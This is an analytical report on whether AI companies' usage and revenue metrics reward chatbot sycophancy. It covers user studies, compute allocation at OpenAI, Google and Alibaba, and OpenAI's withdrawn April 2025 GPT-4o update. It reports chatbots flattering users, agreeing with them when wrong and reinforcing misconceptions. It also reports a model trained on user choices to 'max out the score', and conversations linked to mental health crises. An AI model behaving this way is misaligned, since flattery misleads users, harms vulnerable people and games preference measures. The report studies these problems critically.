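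The chatbot's mode affected how long people used it, with averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive voice. Speech and typing take different amounts of time, so the fairer comparison is between the two voices, and people used the expressive one about 11% longer. A chatbot's manner may therefore affect time spent, but the trial did not vary how much the chatbot flattered people.

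In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this is a correlation. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, but that would not remove the effect of a later breakup.

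After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But whether people used voice or text affected how much time they spent, so the adjusted comparison loses some of the protection that random assignment gives. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

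*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and fewer than 40% finished it. The people who left may have been those who found the chatbot least appealing or had the most going on in their lives.

The same paper includes a survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users. OpenAI offered it to a random sample of advanced voice mode users and to some of its heaviest users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. Both groups said they would be sensitive to changes in its voice or personality. The pop-up survey was optional, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented.

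OpenAI also ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy voice users over three months to detect emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these users rarely showed the signs, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signs mostly held steady or declined, but they increased in a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives had caused this.

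### Users who notice the flattery

People might use a flattering chatbot less once they recognise the flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* by warning some users about it. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

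The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot, and they lowered people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict. The results are still consistent with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right.

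Warnings are therefore an awkward remedy for a company that judges products by usage, because they could reduce return visits while doing little for users' judgement. The result also means a fall in usage is not good evidence that a chatbot has stopped influencing the people who still talk to it.

Some users notice flattery without being warned about it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People described testing the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas, asking the same question with a different slant, and checking its praise against answers from rival models.

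Many of them wrote custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussion. Others learned to skip the compliments. Some moved to a competitor, and some stopped confiding in AI and used it only for practical tasks. A person in that last group might spend much less time on ChatGPT but would still count as a weekly active user.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the forum discussion was positive about the flattery and 9.5% was negative. These figures are rough, because the researchers found the posts by keyword and estimated sentiment from word lists. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma said the validation had helped them. The posts don't show how many people left without posting or never noticed the flattery. They establish that flattery drives some users away, but not whether it drives away more than it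 attracts.

The kind of task may also affect whether people return. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied people debugging machine-learning code with a chatbot. Sycophancy could reinforce novices' misconceptions, and their impressions of the chatbot could differ from how they behaved while using it. Programmers can at least run the code to find out quickly whether the chatbot's advice works.

### Ratings, return visits and lasting use

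These studies measured people's reactions over different periods, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Period | What researchers have measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after a conversation | Ratings, trust and choices between chatbots | People tend to prefer flattery |
| Next-day return | Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again, but not unpaid return visits | Higher after approval than after disapproval |
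| Three to four weeks | Attitudes and attachment in paid trials | Flattery keeps its appeal; friendliness loses some but increases attachment |
| Several months | Heavy ChatGPT use, without varying the model's character | No evidence on flattery |

How likely people say they are to return is a poor measure of whether they do. A person may intend to come back and then forget, or may decide to stay away and then open the app the next evening. Chai's companion-app experiment measured actual retention but not flattery, so it doesn't show whether people return to models that flatter them.

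A direct test would give unpaid users of a live product different versions of the model that vary only in how much they flatter, then count return visits for several months. AI companies are best placed to run this test because they already collect usage data from A/B tests.

The case that a metric rewards flattery is currently strongest when a company trains on immediate ratings. A/B tests lasting a few days plausibly reward it too, since people who like a chatbot and say they will return probably do so somewhat more often. Nobody has shown whether flattery raises or lowers retention over months. It might keep its appeal, or enough people might realize the praise was empty and leave.

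### How an average can hide harm

A company could also measure users' average well-being directly and still miss the people whom flattery harms. Suppose 100 people each use a chatbot 10 days a month. After an update makes it more flattering, 95 use it as often as before and gain 1 point on a 100-point well-being scale. The other five become dependent on it, use it 24 days a month and lose 10 points.

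| | 95 users | 5 users | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Days of use after | 10 | 24 | 10.7 |
| Change in well-being | +1 | −10 | +0.45 |

Use rises by 7% and average well-being improves, so the update would pass a guardrail against a fall in average well-being. But the whole increase in use comes from the five people the update harmed. A better guardrail would block the update if the share of people whose well-being dropped sharply was higher in the group that got it than in the group that didn't.

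In the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more would show this pattern, or about 43,000 more per million users. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis of addiction, but an average engagement score would not reveal it.

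In the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were larger in people with weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI advice. A company that protected only the users it had identified as lonely or dependent could therefore miss small harmful effects spread across everyone else.

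## Who has been given compute, and on what grounds

AI companies don't publish their compute allocation records, so outsiders rely on company statements, one leaked memo and accounts from employees, most of them anonymous. Executives tend to describe their own decisions as principled, and researchers who were denied compute have more reason to talk to reporters than those who received it. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, with a little on Google and Alibaba.

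### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its cofounders, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. By late May 2024 both had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

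OpenAI made the promise in a company statement, but the evidence that it broke the promise comes mostly from anonymous sources. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

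Leike gave part of this account publicly after resigning, writing on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the promised 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year without breaking the promise.

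The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year. If the promise was based on that amount, a fifth of it would be 0.04 gigawatts. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, so a team that still held its full share would have had about 2% of the company's capacity. The percentage would be higher if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

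Most of Kahn's sources blamed internal politics. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, and sources said the team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for chips. This would be a clear example of the influence costs that Milgrom and Roberts described, since the team's research had not become less valuable. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the boardroom fight can't be the whole explanation.

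OpenAI's leaders may also have preferred a different kind of safety research. When Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, they argued for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which puts more weight on the models a company is currently building than on theories about future ones. A leader who believed this could have refused the team's requests for reasons unrelated to products.

The sources do not mention a usage metric. A usage formula would have given the team no more compute than it got, because the team had no product and so no users to count.

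Brockman later said in a September 2026 interview with Stratechery that a lot of compute had gone into safety and alignment work on the Astra model, according to 卜's summary in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*. He didn't say what share, so nobody outside the company can check the claim as Kahn checked the earlier one.

### Compute credits and refusals

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times investigation republished in The Irish Times, reports that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT, according to 10 current and former employees.

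Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project. Several people close to the company said that in the preceding months, researchers outside language models were often refused credits or given too little compute to test their ideas. A partial grant can be as bad as a refusal. If an experiment needs 1,000 GPUs to give a clear result and the researcher gets only 200, the company uses 200 GPUs and learns little.

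The teams behind Sora, a video generator, and DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that this research included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

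Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on long-term research, with 55 going to language models and 5 to other subjects. Chen's statement would be true, and a researcher working on another subject would still repeatedly be refused compute. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how it divides its long-term research compute by subject.

The most prominent person to leave was Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. He was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

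People familiar with the dispute also gave a scientific explanation, saying that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. That is a normal reason for a chief scientist to refuse a request, even at a laboratory with no customers. At OpenAI it is hard to separate from commercial motives, because the architecture Pachocki favoured also ran the company's most popular product.

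Competition could also explain the shift. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. A company worried about benchmarks would direct compute to language models even if it never looked at its user numbers.

There is some evidence that compute was not allocated by a simple usage rule. Such a rule should have given image-generation teams ample compute, since by Brockman's account image generators were in heavy demand, yet the DALL-E team felt short of resources. The comparison is rough, because the feature in demand may not have been that team's own work, but it suggests that executives were judging projects by what they would do for ChatGPT's language model.

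### What OpenAI said about Sora

OpenAI had discontinued Sora by the end of April 2026. *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as IPO Pressure Builds* (Dautovic, 2026) listed it among the company's underperforming features without mentioning compute. In his September interview, Brockman blamed the compute shortage for the cancellation.

Brockman was speaking months after the decision, and he didn't say how many chips the cancellation freed or which team received them. Sora's poor performance may also have been partly a result of having too little compute. If the team was already short of compute in the winter, as people told the Financial Times, its product would probably have improved more slowly than rival products, giving executives a better case for closing it. A budget rule can compound a shortage in this way, but so can decisions made without a formula. No published figures show whether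 the shortage or the poor results came first.

### The memo of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that named a single main measure for the company's work. Bloomberg saw the memo and reported on it the next day. Unlike most of the evidence about OpenAI, the memo is in an executive's own words.

*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measure is "time-discounted revenue". Brockman told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. He called weekly users a proxy metric, because such figures "require a second step to turn into revenue". Weekly users had previously been the number the company prized most, and it had set a target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, which it missed.

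OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* had earlier described a cycle in which compute supports research, research produces better models, better models attract users, and users bring in revenue. The memo keeps that cycle but has employees judge their projects by the last step, revenue.

Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the money a project should bring in later. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users*, noted that it is not a generally accepted metric. The standard formula for a sum R that arrives in t years is

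present value = R / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where r is the discount rate, meaning how much less the company values money for each year it has to wait. The published reports don't give OpenAI's rate, but two invented projects show how much depends on it.

| Project | Revenue | When it arrives | Value now at 15% a year | Value now at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | In six months | $93 million | $85 million |
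| B | $150 million | In two years | $113 million | $77 million |

Project B is better at any discount rate below about 31% a year. So the metric alone wouldn't make OpenAI impatient, because a big enough payoff in two years can beat a smaller one in six months.

The impatience comes from a separate instruction, in which Brockman wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months. He has a point, since nobody can forecast AI revenue two years ahead with much confidence. But under a strict six-month limit, Project B would lose at any discount rate.

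Brockman wrote that revenue would be the most important business metric and that greater efficiency would let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". He could have meant serving more paying customers with the same chips, moving chips from research to products, or favouring research that leads to sales. The published passages do not set any team's share of compute or replace Chen's process for ranking research projects.

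Brockman also said OpenAI would keep making long-term bets, such as using AI to develop drugs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, he described keeping general reasoning models at the frontier as the company's most sustained investment. His reason was that OpenAI expected these models to be the most important basis of its revenue over the next two years. The core research programme therefore seems safe for now, though its claim to compute would weaken if the models stopped selling.

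The memo told staff to welcome any outside pressures that make the company better run, but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). It is hard to know how an employee would apply this instruction, because a researcher who thinks a profitable feature is bad for users could cite the second half, and her manager could cite the first.

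A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told Bloomberg that the company still intends to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users. About 100 million of them pay for a subscription, so the other 1.1 billion can bring in revenue only by seeing ads or subscribing later. Ads earn money only when people are in the app to see them, so a revenue target could still reward time spent there.

The new measure could be better for candour than a count of weekly users. If flattery attracts users this month but makes them lose trust and cancel their subscriptions next year, an accurate forecast of future revenue would include that loss, unlike a weekly user count. However, the six-month horizon would exclude the loss, as well as the benefit of more accurate answers if customers took a year to notice them.

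Forecasts are also easier to exaggerate than retention figures, and the people best placed to predict what a project will earn are usually the ones requesting the compute. OpenAI may have given up one of the main advantages of using a metric when it moved from counting users to estimating future revenue.

### The reason for delaying the share listing

The memo attributed the change to the planned share listing, which would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given almost the opposite reason for staying private. When it announced in June 2026 that it had filed to go public, it said the listing might take a while because it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company", Fortune reported.

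Altman was more explicit in September, when he ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 because it had a lot to do, including meeting the demands of safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

Money may also have influenced the timing. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly suggested in private that the company wait until 2027 to list because it was missing revenue targets while committing to huge spending. In August she told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On the day Brockman sent his memo, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly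 20% below its target. OpenAI replied that its enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing quickly.

Yildirim concluded that, if the report of the memo was accurate, safety was not OpenAI's key priority in the months before the listing, but this goes further than the memo does. A company can rank its commercial projects by revenue and still let a safety test stop a launch, and OpenAI had shelved a model for failing alignment tests that same autumn. It is unclear whether alignment researchers also have to estimate the revenue from their projects before starting them. If they do, some of the work Altman wanted to protect from shareholders would still face questions about revenue inside the company.

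### Google's researchers and its customers

Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them to other companies. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google's AI researchers, including teams at Google DeepMind, were competing for computing power that the company was also selling to Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's deal alone includes five gigawatts over five years, more than two and a half times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

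Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said researchers need a lot of chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale. Google did not dispute the report of internal competition and said compute was scarce across the industry.

An outside customer has an advantage over Google's own researchers, regardless of the merits of anyone's research. Anthropic pays a known price for each chip, whereas a DeepMind researcher can offer only the possibility of a discovery. Google may be right to sell, since the revenue can pay for more chips later, but the cloud division's accounts don't show what a researcher loses when an experiment waits six months.

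Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said Google rations compute internally by managers' seniority. He is an outside observer, so his account is weaker evidence than an allocation record. If he is right, Google's researchers face the lobbying problem that economists found in internal capital markets, and a usage metric could help by giving junior teams a number to support their requests.

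The Next Web also linked the shortage to departures, including that of Ioannis Antonoglou, a longtime DeepMind researcher who left for a start-up. Researchers join start-ups for many reasons, including money and independence, and a small company seldom has more chips than Google.

The revenue in this case comes from renting out hardware, so it gives Google no particular reason to prefer warmth to accuracy in its own models. Anthropic pays the same for a chip whatever Google's chatbot is like. Renting out the chips would leave fewer for every kind of research, including research on candour.

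### The departures at Alibaba

On 3 March 2026, Lin Junyang resigned as technical leader of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. Several colleagues announced they were leaving too, and the next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, held an emergency meeting with staff.

Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports questions about why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own teams were short of chips and staff. Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, conceded that the team had long worked with limited resources. He attributed the difference to several historical factors and said the company was working on a broader plan, but gave no details. Executives also said that Qwen's main model was Alibaba's top priority and that a reorganisation would bring it more resources.

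Zhou's answer is unusual because a senior manager confirmed the shortage in front of the people who had complained about it. Qwen insiders had also said that limited compute slowed their work. The core team had just over 100 people, compared with a reported figure of nearly 2,000 for the equivalent team at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

The shortage may not have caused Lin's resignation. Cheng reported that Lin had wanted to bring the language, image, video and code teams together, while the reorganisation would divide Qwen by function. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) gives another explanation, from an anonymous insider. Alibaba sometimes assigns several teams to the same important project, and Lin was competing with a group under Steven Hoi, a well-known AI researcher. According to the insider, Hoi's results were disappointing,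 while Lin's team had just delivered the Qwen 3.5 models. If that is accurate, Lin was ahead when he left, which doesn't fit the idea that he lost a contest for resources because of his team's results.

The Alibaba case matters here mainly because of rumours on X that Feng, a software entrepreneur, collected in the blog post *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen*. One explanation was that Alibaba had been pushing consumer metrics, such as daily active users, onto the teams that train its basic models. Another was that too much compute went to meeting delivery demands and too little to frontier research. Feng warned that some details were hard to verify.

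Alibaba had a reason to give its model teams a target for daily users, but it is unconfirmed that managers did so. The company had launched a Qwen app in November 2025, and ByteDance's rival app, Doubao, was approaching 200 million daily users. If confirmed, this would be the most direct known case of a company judging its model builders by daily use, though it wouldn't show that the teams' compute depended on meeting the target.

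Qwen would have looked like the world's leading team to a manager who counted downloads, but like a team falling behind to one who counted use. Lu reported that people had downloaded Qwen's openly available models more than a billion times since April 2023, far more than any competitor's. Yet in one week of February 2026, Qwen was not among the five most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

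### How far usage explains the budgets

None of these cases shows a research team's compute rising or falling with its usage figures. The reported reasons for giving or refusing chips include scientific judgement, relevance to ChatGPT, a leader's standing, and money from outside customers. Some of these reasons would have led to much the same decisions as a usage formula, so it is easy to infer a formula without evidence that one was used.

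Usage probably affects research budgets at OpenAI, but indirectly. Executives seem to have favoured work that would improve ChatGPT, which is central to the company largely because so many people use it. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's protection from competitors had shifted "from research to user behaviour". If OpenAI's leaders agree with her, they have good reason to put ChatGPT first.

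Favouring work on a popular product doesn't necessarily mean favouring work that makes it more popular. A preference for ChatGPT wouldn't by itself decide between a project to make it less flattering and a project to make people use it longer, because both are equally relevant to it. The December memo's instruction to consider the effect on revenue before starting a project could. The researcher with the flattery project would then need to argue that candour increases revenue within about six months, and the evidence on whether people return to flattering models is too limited to support that argument.

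### Whether any budget changed a model's character

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 came out of post-training and launch decisions, and there is no evidence that the Superalignment team, which ended in May 2024, would have influenced either if it had been better funded. The team worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, which is very different work from testing a chatbot for sycophancy.

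Andrea Vallone's departure from OpenAI is more relevant. She led the company's research on model policy and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The newspaper did not report that she asked for compute to study that attachment, or that executives refused because the attached users were good for usage figures. Such a refusal would directly link usage metrics to a compute decision, which none of the other cases do. Her mission could have been impossible because she lacked chips, because she lacked authority over launches, or because the problem was too difficult.

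Compute may also matter less for character than for other research. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher made five models warmer and less accurate by training them on 3,667 rewritten responses, a tiny dataset for a large laboratory. Doing the same to a frontier model, with enough testing to catch side effects, would take far more compute. But a team that wants to make a chatbot more candid may still need permission to release its version more than thousands of extra GPUs. If so, a small compute budget would be a poor explanation for a flattering model.

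The memo at least provides a date to measure from. Researchers could give the same sycophancy tests to OpenAI's models from before and after December 2026, and to models from companies that kept their old priorities. If inappropriate agreement rose by 6 percentage points at OpenAI and by 4 elsewhere, only about 2 points would need an explanation specific to OpenAI. The memo might explain some of that difference, but it could have acted through training signals or launch decisions as easily as through budgets, and researchers would need OpenAI's allocation records to tell which.

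## How usage targets shaped ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's decisions about training and releasing ChatGPT are much better documented than how it divided chips among research teams. The company published two accounts of the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025, and dozens of employees have since talked to reporters. These sources show that users' approval and return rates influenced how OpenAI trained the chatbot and which version it released. OpenAI also made some decisions that went against the usage figures, and several where nobody outside the company can tell how the figures affected the outcome.

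### How OpenAI began counting users

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial. Researchers were used to judging a system by how impressive its demonstrations were, and they asked why it would matter whether people used it. His account appears in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

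In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in its *Model Release Notes*, saying that people tended to prefer it, according to experiments and feedback. The company said it would have liked to explain how the replies differed, but was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

### Local user preference optimization

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. It did well with users largely because of a training method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies to the same message and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training described this in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

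The Journal didn't report the details of the method. A common approach is to train a second model to predict which reply a user will pick, then train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. Because there is so much data, training can pick up a preference too slight for a human tester to notice. If 51% of people prefer the more flattering of two replies, a million comparisons will put that result about 20 standard errors from an even split.

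Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two models and vote for one. The method also produced a large rise in daily active users, which one person who had worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Staff could follow the rise on internal dashboards.

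Despite the weak science results, users may have been rewarding more than flattery, since a reply can be clearer or better organised without containing any more science. But the LM Arena result did little to confirm that the model had improved, because OpenAI had trained the model to win much the same kind of user choice that the site measures. One of the Journal's sources described the method as copying users' preferences to "max out the score".

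Here OpenAI was using approval as a training signal. The number of daily users then rose, which encouraged engineers to keep using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. OpenAI has not published the size of the rise or a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without user choices, so the claim that LUPO caused the rise depends on the judgement of people who worked there.

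### Emotional attachment before the scandal

If training on approval made GPT-4o more attractive as a companion, the effect should have appeared well before 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers used software to find recurring themes and a language model to label each post, then calculated each theme's share of daily posts.

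They then fitted a line to each theme:

share on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting share, τⱼ is the date of a model release, and γⱼ is the change in the line's slope after that release. For example, if a release raised the slope from zero to 0.002 percentage points a day, the theme's share would be 1 percentage point higher after 500 days. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 resampled sets of posts and kept only the turning points that appeared in at least half of the fits.

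Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were in both groups, so these were mostly different people. A monitoring method designed by Dai and colleagues could have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before the update that made sycophancy a public issue. OpenAI was already studying emotional use with MIT that autumn.

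The timing fits the Journal's account of GPT-4o's training but doesn't show that the training was the cause. The fitted lines could bend only at one of twelve release dates, so the analysis might have attributed a gradual change in the spring of 2024 to GPT-4o's release. ChatGPT also gained a memory feature in April 2024 and a more expressive voice that summer. Dai and colleagues made no formal causal claim, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Still, their results make it unlikely that the number of people attached to ChatGPT began to grow only in the spring of 2025.

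### How HH won

For the April 2025 update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

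The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise of users. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Managers released HH anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April, and Sam Altman announced that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

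Users quickly began to complain about ChatGPT's flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the warning more mildly than the employees did. It wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. Possibly nobody turned the Slack discussion into a formal objection. But OpenAI agreed that it had to choose between favourable test results and its testers' misgivings, and that it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...".

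HH is therefore a clear case of a usage metric acting as a launch test. The four employees' evidence suggests that daily return was among the "usage patterns" OpenAI measures in A/B tests, a term it has not defined. No one has reported how much daily return counted in the decision compared with users' stated preferences. HH did better on both, so either alone might have been enough for it to win.

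OpenAI's written rules did little to prevent sycophancy. Its Model Spec said the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune reported after the launch. But OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so a model could break the rule and still pass every test.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the launch. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

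In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The café owner example illustrated this kind of reversal.

Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Suppose people start to notice flattery when it reaches 10 on some scale, and each of three changes adds 4 points to a model that starts at zero. Each change would pass on its own, but a model with all three would score 12. A company that approves changes one at a time needs to test the combined model for flattery.

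The two explanations aren't fully consistent. The first described thumbs votes as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presented a reward based on them as new. OpenAI may have used the votes differently before. Neither explanation mentioned training on side-by-side choices, which the Journal's sources said had been important to GPT-4o from the start and continued through later updates.

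OpenAI also didn't publish the weights of its reward signals or results from versions of HH trained without the new signal. It said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The diagnosis that thumbs votes were the main cause is credible, and the Times reported that the company's own teams had reached a similar conclusion, but outsiders can't calculate how much of the flattery came from the votes.

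### The version that stayed

OpenAI restored an earlier version from late March, which staff called GG, and told the public that this version gave "more balanced responses". But Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

GG is a problem for OpenAI's diagnosis. It came out about a month before the update that introduced the new reward for thumbs votes, so that reward can't explain why GG flattered people. Training on side-by-side choices might explain it, since that training had started much earlier.

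OpenAI seems to have gone back to GG, a flattering model, because of its abilities rather than its effect on usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG had made gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI would have lost by returning to a version older than GG. Any company that judges a model as a whole could make the same choice, even if it never looks at how many people come back.

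Some of the most serious reports about ChatGPT also began before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody had before and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for many of these cases. The cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, and OpenAI has said it is unclear how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

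At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Managers could see that more people were returning to ChatGPT, but they had no figure for how many were becoming more distressed.

That spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and put more resources into understanding and fixing it. It is unclear from reports whether those resources included chips. If the reports describe a budget decision, it favoured work on reducing a harm over work on growth.

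### GPT-5's cooler manner

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at tasks including coding and creative writing.

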